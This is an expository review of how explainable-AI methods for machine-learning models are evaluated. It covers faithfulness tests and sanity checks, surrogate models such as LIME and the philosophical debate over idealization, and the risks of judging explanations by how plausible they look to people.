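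Infidelity can also conflict with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the measures for rationales. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega construct a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of 0 for single removals. But its top two features, used as a rationale, do worse on both measures than those of two other attributions whose infidelity is above 25.

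### What replaces a deleted region

Unlike a word deleted from a sentence, a region removed from an image has to be replaced with something. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied this problem with a model that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They tested several saliency methods, which produce heat maps of the regions that supposedly mattered to the model. For each of 116 test scans, they removed regions 5% at a time, supposedly most important first, and recorded the model's confidence. If a map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so its average over the whole process should be low.

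Painting the regions an extreme black gave an average of 0.346 for the best method and 0.355 for a random order. The black patches were darker than anything in the real scans, so they probably disrupted the model whichever regions they covered. Excluding the regions from the model's internal calculations instead gave averages of 0.336 for the best methods and 0.512 for the random order, so the test could now separate good maps from random ones.

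Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the tester removes regions, but their figures suggest a weaker effect at the top of the ranking. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout came first and second, or tied for first, under all four ways of removing regions, and the gaps between them were well within the margins of error. The study covers only one model, which classified 57% of the scans correctly.

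### Scrambling the model

Another test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that still looks the same afterward cannot show what the network had learned.

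Plain gradients, which measure how much the score responds to a small change in each pixel, passed this check, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its map of a bird stayed the same even when every layer had random weights. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a model. Such outlines look convincing because people would expect the pixels along a bird's edges to affect the score.

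Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data. The networks could only memorize the shuffled labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it.

Passing the check does not make a method faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. A method does well on the check if its maps change a lot, and random noise changes every time. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain conditions, uncorrelated noise gets the best possible result on a standard measure of how much two maps differ. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their success on the check.

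Failing the check is not always conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. Even an untrained network may respond mainly to it, so the correct maps for the trained and untrained networks could be nearly the same. They created tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so the method passed the check.

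Binder and colleagues found another problem with scrambling only the layers near the output. The remaining layers still filter out features such as plain grass or the surface of a lake, so a faithful map should still leave them out. In one network, even the class scores remained correlated with the original scores after the scrambling. Guided Backpropagation also did better than plain gradients when the team blurred the regions each method marked as important and measured the effect on the prediction. They advise against using the scrambling check to rank methods.

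None of these critics defends explanations that are independent of the model. Their evidence supports the narrower rule that an unchanged map counts against a method if the correct map should have changed. Researchers still use the check in this more limited role. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for instance, includes it as a complementary diagnostic and notes its shortcomings.

The same idea has raised doubts about newer methods that explain the inside of language models. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Another language model then describes each feature, and researchers score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that these scores were often similar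 for trained language models and models with random weights. A random model still processes text, so the descriptions of its features may be accurate, but those features mostly responded to one or a few particular words. A high score therefore does not show that a description captures anything the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested found only 7–9% of these features, despite accounting for 71% of the variation in the data.

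### How consistent the tests are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed psychologists' methods for checking whether different examiners and questionnaires give consistent results. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks the saliency methods. The ranking could vary from image to image on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It also depended on details such as whether the tester replaced a pixel with the average colour or a random one. Different measures of faithfulness did not seem to measure the same thing.

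A doctor has an explanation of one patient's score, and a method that does well on average over thousands of images may still explain that score wrongly.

Tests of explanations in words have similar problems. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two faithfulness tests on explanations that four language models gave for their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, the tests disagreed on 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected if each test's result were decided by a fair coin flip.

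### No verdict without a definite claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement arises because the tests check different claims. According to their analysis, every test of this type involves three choices:

- what the explanation claims about the model, and so which response from the model would support it;
- which altered inputs to compare with the original;
- how to combine the results of the comparisons into one score.

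They rewrote eight published tests in this form. In some, the attribution has to predict how the score will change. In others, the score has to fall when the important features are removed, or stay high when only those features remain.

In the A-or-B model, {A} is faithful if it means "A was enough for this score" and unfaithful if it means "without A, the score would have been lower". The rationale does not show which meaning is intended. In the loan example, the bank wrote, "The model relied on the words 'two payments missed' in your credit file." Suppose the model refuses anyone with missed payments or a low income, and this applicant has both. The bank's sentence is true in the first sense, because the missed payments were enough for a refusal. But the applicant may well conclude that clearing the arrears will get them the loan, which is false because the model would still refuse them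 for their low income.

We can't judge whether an explanation is faithful until someone specifies what it claims, and Shanklin and colleagues think the explanation's purpose should guide that choice. They apply this idea to the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants, where the law settles some of the choices and leaves others open.

In the breast MRI study, for example, Grad-CAM tied for the best result when it was used in its normal way, to produce a map for one particular diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three diagnoses, it did worse than any other method tested, though still slightly better than a random order. The averaged map shows which regions matter to the diagnoses in general, but the test measured confidence in only one of them.

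### Other accounts of the disagreement

Some of the disagreement between tests comes from measurement error, as the black patches on the MRI scans show. If all of it did, the tests would be imperfect measures of the same property, and better tests should eventually agree. But in the A-or-B example every score is exact, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness still give opposite results for {A}. More careful measurement would not make them agree.

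Researchers could also mean different things by faithfulness, as people do by fairness or privacy. Shanklin and colleagues reject this for the tests they studied, because all of those tests judge an explanation by the model's outputs. But their argument is weakened by the fact that their framework admits only tests that use outputs, so the tests agree partly because of how they were chosen. The two programs that look for A and B in different orders produce the same outputs for every text, so no such test can tell them apart. A developer who wants to repair the first program needs to know that it looks for A first, while someone who only wants to know which edits would change the score does not. There is a real disagreement about whether faithfulness concerns a model's internal steps or just its behaviour, although the purpose of the explanation can often decide which matters.

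Some researchers are more sceptical. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some of the measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is a sensible goal for at least some networks that process graphs. Given the evidence that the tests are inconsistent, a hospital has good reason to distrust a supplier who advertises an explanation method as "92% faithful" without naming the test.

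Explanations are still worth checking, because some claims about a model are easy to test. The bank can check its counterfactual with a single run of the model, and the hospital can check the effect of the asthma term just as easily. Claims about a region of a breast scan are harder to check, because the result may depend on what the tester replaces the region with.

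## Simplified stand-in models: useful distortion or false account

Many explanations that auditors test come from surrogate models, simpler models that imitate a black box. A surrogate almost always disagrees with the original on some inputs. Critics conclude that its explanations are false, while defenders compare it to the simplified models that scientists use to understand gases or animal behaviour.

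### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a surrogate model for one decision at a time, in five steps.

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by changing a loan applicant's income and debts, or by greying out patches of a photograph.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
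3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original. A common choice is exp(−*d*²/*σ*²), where *d* is the distance and *σ* sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, so that errors on the closest copies count most.
5. Read off the linear model's coefficients and present them as the influence of each feature.

Suppose a shop has a model that predicts its profit as *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₁ is sales in thousands of units and *x*₂ is the profit on each unit in pounds. Nobody would need LIME for a model this simple, but that makes it easy to see what LIME gets wrong. The shop sells 2,000 units at a profit of £1 each, so the input is (2, 1) and the output is 2, meaning £2,000. Here are four altered copies, each of which changes both inputs by 0.5:

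| Sales *x*₁ | Profit per unit *x*₂ | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.5 |

All four are equally far from the original, so they get the same weight. Raising *x*₁ from 1.5 to 2.5 raises the model's average output from 1.5 to 2.5, which gives *x*₁ a coefficient of 1. Raising *x*₂ from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the average from 1 to 3, which gives *x*₂ a coefficient of 2. The best linear fit is therefore

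*g* = 2 + (*x*₁ − 2) + 2(*x*₂ − 1)

A real run would use thousands of random copies and get coefficients close to these. The shop would learn that another 1,000 sales add £1,000 and that another £1 on each unit adds £2,000.

At (3, 1) the surrogate and the model both give 3. But at (3, −1), where the shop sells 3,000 units at a loss of £1 each, the surrogate gives −1 and the model gives −3. The surrogate also predicts that selling more would reduce the loss, when each extra unit would add £1 to it.

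They differ by *f* − *g* = (*x*₁ − 2)(*x*₂ − 1). The surrogate is exact when only one input changes, but its error grows when both do. The coefficients don't show this. If LIME changed both inputs by 2 instead of 0.5, it would find the same coefficients, but the surrogate would be wrong by £4,000 on every copy instead of £250.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin argues that separate explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched what the black box computes on every input, people could use the explanation to make the predictions and would not need the black box. So any simpler explanation of a black box that people do need must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation model that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. Rudin thinks that people who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the black box either.

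Strictly, this argument implies that an explanation is either wrong somewhere or perfect, in which case the black box was unnecessary. Rudin can accept both possibilities, because both favour using a model that people can read. The black box is sometimes unnecessary, as in a case that Páez describes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. Jung and colleagues used 165,000 cases to build simple checklists for deciding which defendants to release before trial. A checklist with only two features, the defendant's age and any earlier failure to appear in court, did as well as random forests (which combine many decision trees) trained on 64 features. Páez presents the checklist as a simple surrogate, but a court that had it would have little reason to use a random forest.

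The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg has made a similar point about SHAP. According to *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog post about one of her talks, SHAP is provably right for simple additive models, but its numbers are not meaningful for complex ones.

Rudin's argument shows that a surrogate is wrong about at least one input, but the surrogate may still be right about the decision at hand. The shop's surrogate is wrong at (3, −1), but that doesn't matter to a manager who only wants to know how much another 1,000 sales would bring in at the current price. If a bank's surrogate disagrees with its model on one applicant in ten, the bank can run both to check whether they disagree on a given applicant.

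However, a surrogate can correctly predict a refusal and still give the wrong reason for it. People also use explanations to predict what would happen if something changed, so the surrogate has to be right about the alternatives they are considering as well as the present case. Even close alternatives can be a problem. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends approximate explanations that developers test, but cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP can do no better than random guessing.

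### Fleisher's reply: surrogates as scientific models

Babic and colleagues (2021), writing about medical AI, objected that post-hoc explanations give only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they offer need not be the ones behind the prediction. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts that a surrogate model computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives a different output. But Fleisher argues that it can still provide substantial understanding, as the ideal gas law and many other scientific models do even though they also depart from what they represent.

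One example, which Fleisher takes from Potochnik, is a game-theory model of food sharing among vampire bats. The bats have to feed every night, and those that find blood share some of it with those that found none. In the model, bats that share do better in the long run because others share with them. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is plainly false but makes the advantage of sharing easier to see.

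Fleisher finds three benefits of such idealizations in LIME. A linear model is simple enough for people to follow. Its zero coefficients mark features that make no important difference to the decision. It also covers only small changes to the input, which keeps the focus on patterns that people can use. For example, a loan applicant would rather know what a slightly higher income would do than what would happen if they had ten times as many debts.

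LIME can help developers even when its coefficients are inexact. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies, and found that the classifier was relying on snow in the background. A developer would still have seen this if the coefficients had been off by half.

Zero coefficients are riskier. If the shop sold its 2,000 units at no profit, the input would be (2, 0) and LIME would give sales a coefficient of zero. That is right at the current price, because selling more units at no profit earns nothing. But sales will matter as soon as the shop raises its price. A shopkeeper who sees no bar for sales on a chart may conclude that sales never matter, whereas a physicist who sets the interactions between gas particles to zero knows that this is a simplification and when it stops being safe.

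Fleisher concedes that making a simple but false model is trivial, so these benefits count in a surrogate's favour only if it also predicts well. LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered most, and Fleisher allows that successful uses may be rare for now. The reply therefore refutes the claim that surrogates can never provide understanding, but doesn't establish how often they do. Fleisher also doesn't extend the reply to the reasons that a bank owes an applicant. If the bank says it refused a loan because of low income, then low income should be what drove the decision.

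The comparison with science has another weakness. Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with Fleisher that a simplified model can in principle provide some understanding of a neural network. But scientists who simplify a physical process choose what to leave out, so they have a reasonable idea of how much it matters. Nobody knows how a neural network turns its input into its output, so nobody knows when the omitted parts will become important. Their later article, *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025), also addresses this dispute.

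Developers have one advantage over biologists because they can run a black box on any input. If they suspect that a surrogate fails at (3, −1), they can quickly check. But they can't check every input. The pneumonia data had 46 features, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about 70 trillion possible patients. So developers can measure a surrogate's error on the cases that someone cares about, provided they know which cases those are.

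### Sullivan's test for successful idealization

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but points out that Fleisher shows only what methods like LIME aim to do, without testing whether they do it. Sullivan's framework for testing this has five parts. The example in the right-hand column is a simplified explanation of why a bank's model refused a loan.

| Part | What developers have to settle | Refused loan |
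|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for | Understanding why the model refused |
| Practice | What kind of simplification they are making, and what justifies it | Distorting only what made no difference to the refusal |
| Ideals | Which values govern the simplification | As few features as possible, all of which made a difference |
| Rules | Which test would show that it meets those ideals | The model still refuses without the features marked as irrelevant |
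| What users see | Whether readers know what kind of statement they are getting | The applicant knows that it is a simplification |

An idealization fails if it falls short on any part, or if the parts do not fit together. For the practice, Sullivan takes Strevens's view that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference, and considers three rules that could test for it. With *b* for the black box and *e* for the surrogate, they are:

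- *map*: *e*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) for every input *x*;
- *elimination*: removing any of the features that *e* marks as irrelevant leaves *b*'s decision unchanged;
- *prob*: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t*.

LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. But we can learn little from this failure about whether an explanation is any good. If Rudin is right, every surrogate for a black box will fail the rule when people really need that black box. The ideal gas law would fail a similar rule because it is wrong at high pressure.

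Elimination is a better test because developers can apply it to one decision at a time. Sullivan knew of no experiment that measured it, although the sufficiency measure for rationales comes close. The evidence that LIME and SHAP fail is indirect. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer could hide the most important feature from both. The trick works because the altered copies often look unlike real data. For instance, a 19-year-old applicant with 25 years in the same job must be invented. A program can discriminate against real applicants but switch to a harmless rule whenever it detects an invented one, so LIME describes the harmless rule. This shows that the methods can fail badly when someone sets out to fool them, but not how often they fail on models that weren't built to deceive them.

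Supporters of counterfactuals say that these explanations, unlike stand-in models, cannot be false, because they come from the black box itself. Sullivan replies that someone still has to choose which of many true counterfactuals to show, and that the best choice depends on the purpose. If an applicant's race made the biggest difference to a refusal, an explanation of the refusal has to mention it, but advice on how to get the loan next time has to leave it out, because applicants cannot change their race. Sullivan considers it legitimate to omit the main reason from such advice, but only if the applicant knows that the advice does not explain why the model refused.

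A statement can be true of the model and still fail as advice, because advice also has to be right about the world outside the model. Take the bank's statement, "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan." It holds everything else fixed, including the year the applicant has spent in their job. If the applicant can only earn £45,000 by changing employers, their time in the job goes back to zero and the model may refuse them again. Karimi and colleagues surveyed methods for producing such advice and found that most did not try to model how one feature affects another.

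Sullivan's conclusion that idealization failure is widespread comes from comparing published results with one theory of idealization, so using another theory could lead to a different conclusion. One alternative is to use several imperfect models together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds. The attacks Slack and colleagues designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, so an auditor who used both would be harder to fool. But the auditor would need a rule for handling disagreements between the methods, and three conflicting explanations would probably leave a refused applicant more confused.

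### Páez's case for giving up true explanations

Sullivan and Fleisher defend some false statements within explanations. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further and recommends that researchers aim for understanding instead of explanations in the traditional sense. A traditional explanation has to be true, which requires access to the causes of what it explains. Páez thinks a true explanation of a deep neural network's decision is impossible because nobody can trace the decision through the network's millions of interdependent values. But people can still gain understanding from approximate models, much as passengers learn a subway network from a map that distorts its distances.

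Páez describes an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a bridge collapse. The theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer therefore cannot understand why the bridge fell. This is a good reply to anyone who wants every statement in an explanation to be true, but it helps little in judging how much error a surrogate may contain. Newton's physics is off by less than one part in ten trillion for a lorry crossing a bridge at 30 metres per second, while the best method in the comparison Sullivan cites was wrong in at least 15% of cases.

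Some true statements about a black box are easy to get, so it is also an exaggeration to say that true explanations are impossible. For example, one run of the model can confirm the bank's counterfactual. Páez does not count this kind of tinkering as real counterfactual reasoning, because a few trials are weak evidence of how the model behaves in general. That objection is fair if someone wants to understand the whole model, but an applicant who wants to know whether £45,000 would have been enough needs only the one result.

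Páez argues that surrogates must be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations", and that people who don't know where a surrogate breaks down may be worse off for having it. The later paper on toy surrogate models adds that surrogates differ from the usual scientific idealizations. Scientists often simplify because they lack the computing power for an accurate model, and they hope to restore the details one day, but restoring every detail to a surrogate would reproduce the black box. A surrogate also doesn't isolate the one set of factors that made the difference, because many surrogates with different features can fit a model equally well.

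Páez considers a surrogate valuable if it helps people use the model successfully, which researchers can test. Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, then asked people questions such as which groups of patients were at high risk. People answered more questions correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Such tests are not routine. In a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 included users.

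This standard restores part of the truth requirement that Páez drops. People use a model successfully when they correctly predict what it will do. The surrogate may therefore misdescribe how the model works, but the conclusions people draw from the surrogate must be true.

### When a distortion is harmless

When a person is choosing between options, we can say how accurate those conclusions have to be. Suppose the surrogate's score is within *ε* of the model's for every option. If the surrogate scores one option more than 2*ε* above all the others, that option also has the model's highest score, because the surrogate's score can be at most *ε* too high for that option and at most *ε* too low for any other. When the decision depends on whether a score passes a threshold, as with a loan, the surrogate's score has to be more than *ε* away from the threshold to guarantee that the model's score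 is on the same side.

The shop's surrogate meets this condition for one pair of options and not for another:

| Option | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 3,000 units at a profit of 50p | £1,500 | £2,000 |
| Sell 1,500 units at a profit of £2 | £3,000 | £3,500 |
| Sell 4,000 units at a profit of 50p | £2,000 | £3,000 |
| Sell 1,800 units at a profit of £1.50 | £2,700 | £2,800 |

When the manager chooses between selling 3,000 and 1,500 units, the surrogate is wrong by £500 about both options. But it estimates that selling 1,500 would earn £1,500 more, which is more than twice the error, so the manager makes the right choice by the model's standard. When the options are 4,000 and 1,800 units, the surrogate estimates that selling 4,000 would earn £200 more, and its error is as large as £1,000. The manager chooses 4,000, which the model predicts will earn £700 less than 1,800. The surrogate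 is the same in both cases, so whether it is accurate enough depends on the options being compared.

To use this condition, developers must know which options people are considering, including combinations of changes, and run the black box on those options to measure the surrogate's error. The people who receive the explanation must know which options the developers checked. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, the abstract of a talk that makes Fleisher's case, similarly holds that whether an idealization is suitable depends on the model and audience. A list of LIME coefficients alone doesn't include the error or the range of options for which the error is small.

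Accurate predictions are still not enough for someone deciding whether to contest a decision. Suppose a bank's model uses applicants' ethnicity, and one ethnic group makes up the whole of one postcode and lives nowhere else in the area. A surrogate that uses postcode instead could match the model's decision on every real applicant. An applicant who read it would conclude that the bank avoids a certain postcode, and might never find out that they had grounds for a discrimination claim. For someone deciding whether to contest, a simplification is harmless only if it keeps the factor they could complain about.

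## Plausibility: when an explanation convinces its reader

Checking an explanation against the model requires time, access to the model and a decision about what the explanation claims. Asking people whether the explanation looks right is easier. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

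### How researchers measure plausibility

The cheaper method is to compare an explanation with one that people made. Annotators mark the parts of an input that justify the answer, and a program calculates how far their marks agree with the explanation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of HateXplain, a benchmark whose annotators highlighted the text that could justify their decisions. A common score is

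overlap = area that both marked / area that either marked

Suppose a radiologist outlines 100 pixels of a scan, and a heat map highlights 80 pixels, 60 of them inside the outline. Together, the two areas cover 120 pixels, so the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5.

This does not work well for free-text explanations, because they have no single correct wording to be compared with. Researchers can ask users for ratings instead. In a study by Jin's team, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone and then with an AI's answer and a heat map. They rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.5 when their final answer agreed with the AI's and 3.8 when it did not.

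Jin and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that plausible explanations make doctors more likely to accept the AI's answer. The effect remained after they allowed for how easy each scan was. But some doctors may have liked the AI's heat map because they already agreed with its answer.

### A true explanation that looks wrong

Suppose a hospital uses a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Staff scan the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of the image. The model has learned to raise its pneumonia score when the mark is present. One patient's X-ray has the mark and a shadow in the left lung, but the shadow did not affect the score.

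A faithful heat map highlights the corner. It does not overlap with a radiologist's outline of the lung, and most doctors would rate it near zero. A map that highlights the shadow would do well on both measures, although it misrepresents the model. Written explanations can have the same problem. Sun notes that a fluent and persuasive explanation may still fail to capture what influenced a model's output.

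An implausible explanation can still be easy to understand. Jin and colleagues imagine a model that recognises a bee in a photograph by the flower next to it. People shown a heat map over the flower have to guess what it means, but a caption naming the flower makes clear what the model relied on, even though nobody would accept a flower as proof of a bee. The hospital could likewise add the caption "The mark in the corner raised the score." Doctors would understand it immediately and rightly object to it.

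### Why rewarding plausibility can hide a bad reason

Jin and colleagues argue that developers should not use plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. Their argument has five steps.

1. An explanation of a model's decision should show how the model reached it.
2. Explanations that people write describe how people solve the task.
3. The model may solve the task differently.
4. Where it does, rewarding an explanation for resembling a human one rewards it for hiding the difference.
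5. That difference could have alerted a reader to a bad reason, so the reward removes a warning.

They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which shows what is there whether or not the astronomer expected it. The asthma rule and the snow behind the wolves show that step 3 is realistic.

Step 4 depends on what the developers change. If they retrain the X-ray model until its faithful heat maps fall on the lungs, they have improved the model. Jin and colleagues accept this benefit but credit it to the model rather than the explanation method. If the developers keep the model and switch to a method that highlights the lungs more often, the model still relies on the mark, and the doctors can no longer see that it does.

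Comparing only methods that have passed a test of faithfulness helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the model gives a high score if it finds either the mark or a shadow, and this patient's image has both. The explanations "the mark was enough" and "the shadow was enough" are then both true. A developer who always picks the explanation closest to the radiologist's will show only the shadow, so nobody will learn that the mark alone would also have produced a high score.

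Jin and colleagues also tested 16 explanation methods on models that graded brain tumours. They called an explanation misleading if it was highly plausible but the model gave the correct answer a low probability. Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. This follows partly from the definition, because a method that makes every answer look good also makes the wrong ones look good. The methods also differed in faithfulness, so the result does not show what would happen among equally faithful methods.

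Plausibility can help people decide if it is higher when the AI is right. Suppose a person either accepts the AI's answer or decides alone. Let *A* be the AI's accuracy and *H* the person's, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that the person accepts a right answer and a wrong one. If the person's own accuracy is the same in both kinds of case,

team accuracy = *Aa* + *H*[*A*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *A*)(1 − *b*)]

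With *A* = 90% and *H* = 80%, the results are:

| Explanations | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly plausible throughout | 70% | 70% | 87% |
| Very plausible throughout | 95% | 95% | 89.5% |
| Plausible mainly when the AI is right | 90% | 30% | 93.8% |

Making every explanation more convincing brings the team's accuracy closer to the AI's 90% but never above it. Jin and colleagues proved more generally that if plausibility is independent of whether the AI is right, the team cannot be more accurate than the better of its two members.

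The formula does not include faithfulness, so the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined could help people without being faithful. With real methods, plausibility is a weaker signal of whether the model is right. Jin's team tested the 16 methods on brain tumours and found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision. In an earlier comparison on two medical tasks, they found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions.

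### What readers add to a faithful explanation

Readers can also draw false conclusions from an explanation that is both faithful and plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trace this to *social attribution*, people's habit of explaining behaviour by intentions. They cite a 1944 experiment in which viewers attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. People who see a highlighted word may similarly assume that the model chose it as a person would, either as evidence for a decision or as a summary of what mattered.

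In their main example, a selector reads a whole text and highlights some words, and a predictor then makes a decision from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlighted words a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. In an invented case, the system reads the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short," highlights "disappointed" and wrongly classifies the review as negative.

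Suppose that in the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", since people also write "not disappointed". Suppose also that the developers trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The selector could then learn to classify the review by "Iran" but select "disappointed" to pass on.

For example, suppose half of all reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but 90% of those that also mention Iran are. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only when the review mentions Iran, the predictor learns that the word means "negative" 90% of the time, because the word has become a code for "Iran".

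| What a reader might conclude | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| The predictor saw only "disappointed". | Yes |
| That word was enough for the predictor to answer "negative". | Yes |
| The system chose the word before it judged the review. | No, the selector had already judged it |
| No other word affected the verdict. | No, "Iran" decided it |
| The verdict would be the same for a film about Hawaii. | No, it would be positive |

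The developers can prove the first statement, but someone who wants to challenge the system needs to know about the last two.

Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for hidden signals in real systems of this kind. They trained a separate program to guess a system's answer from only the positions of the highlighted words. When the task was to sort news into four categories, the program guessed correctly 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used the positions.

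More plausible highlights would not solve the problem, because training for plausibility already produced the more plausible choice, "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of the steps instead. The model first decides using the full text, a selector then picks words, and the model must reach the same decision from those words alone. This ensures that the words support the verdict. In the example, "disappointed" would probably fail the check, since only half the reviews containing it are negative. But if the review also contained "awful", the selector could highlight that and still leave out "Iran", and readers who took the highlight for the whole reason would still be wrong.

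### How often readers go too far

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people make such inferences. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was faithful. Participants judged whether statements were true, false or impossible to infer.

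One explanation was a bar chart of each feature's importance to the model. About 68% of participants correctly judged a statement about what the chart showed. But many also accepted or rejected a claim such as "increasing one's BMI and Insulin would increase the predicted risk", even though the chart showed only how much each feature mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the risk. Those who made this kind of mistake were more confident than those who realised they could not tell from the chart.

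Participants were best at spotting missing information when given counterfactuals, but only 39% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Overall, participants chose "cannot infer" about twice in eight questions, although it was correct four times. Most knew little or nothing about machine learning, and each explanation came with only one question about missing information, so the exact percentages may not carry over to doctors or loan officers.

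Coloured text has a similar problem. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that the length of a word and of its sentence affected how important lay readers thought the word was to the model. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that the words next to it also affected this judgement. Readers could therefore rank the words' importance wrongly even when the colours are correct.

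### The case for explanations that people can follow

A faithful explanation informs people only if they can follow it. Xuan and colleagues also showed participants the complete structure of each model, but only half of them correctly judged a statement about what the model would do.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) base explanations on how people already think about a task. They asked ten people how they recognise fake product reviews, then prompted a language model to classify reviews and explain its verdicts using the same cues. One explanation mentioned that the reviewer had bought the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. Then 166 online shoppers compared these explanations with words highlighted by an established method. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers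 favour the written explanations, the averages ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction.

People might prefer the written version because they can check its reasons, such as the contradiction about the presents, against the review without knowing anything about the model. Participants often found the highlighted words arbitrary, and real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary.

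But the shoppers' preference is weak evidence of whether the explanations were true of the model. Naveed and colleagues prompted for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" and did not try to reproduce the classifier's logic or test whether the explanations were faithful to it. They asked participants which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, but participants had no way of knowing. The language model had also classified every review correctly, so nobody saw a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict.

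Another risk of using people's own cues is that the cues may be wrong. Several of the ten interviewees distrusted long, detailed reviews and trusted short, plain ones. One of them had learned from the system's classifications that fake reviews are not necessarily long and polished. An explanation that appealed to the old belief would have been less useful, though more familiar.

Naveed and colleagues recognise the danger of persuasive explanations that have little connection to the model. They propose judging explanations on two criteria. "Model-fit" is whether people can understand and check the system's decision, and "world-fit" is whether the explanation connects the decision to evidence that people can assess.

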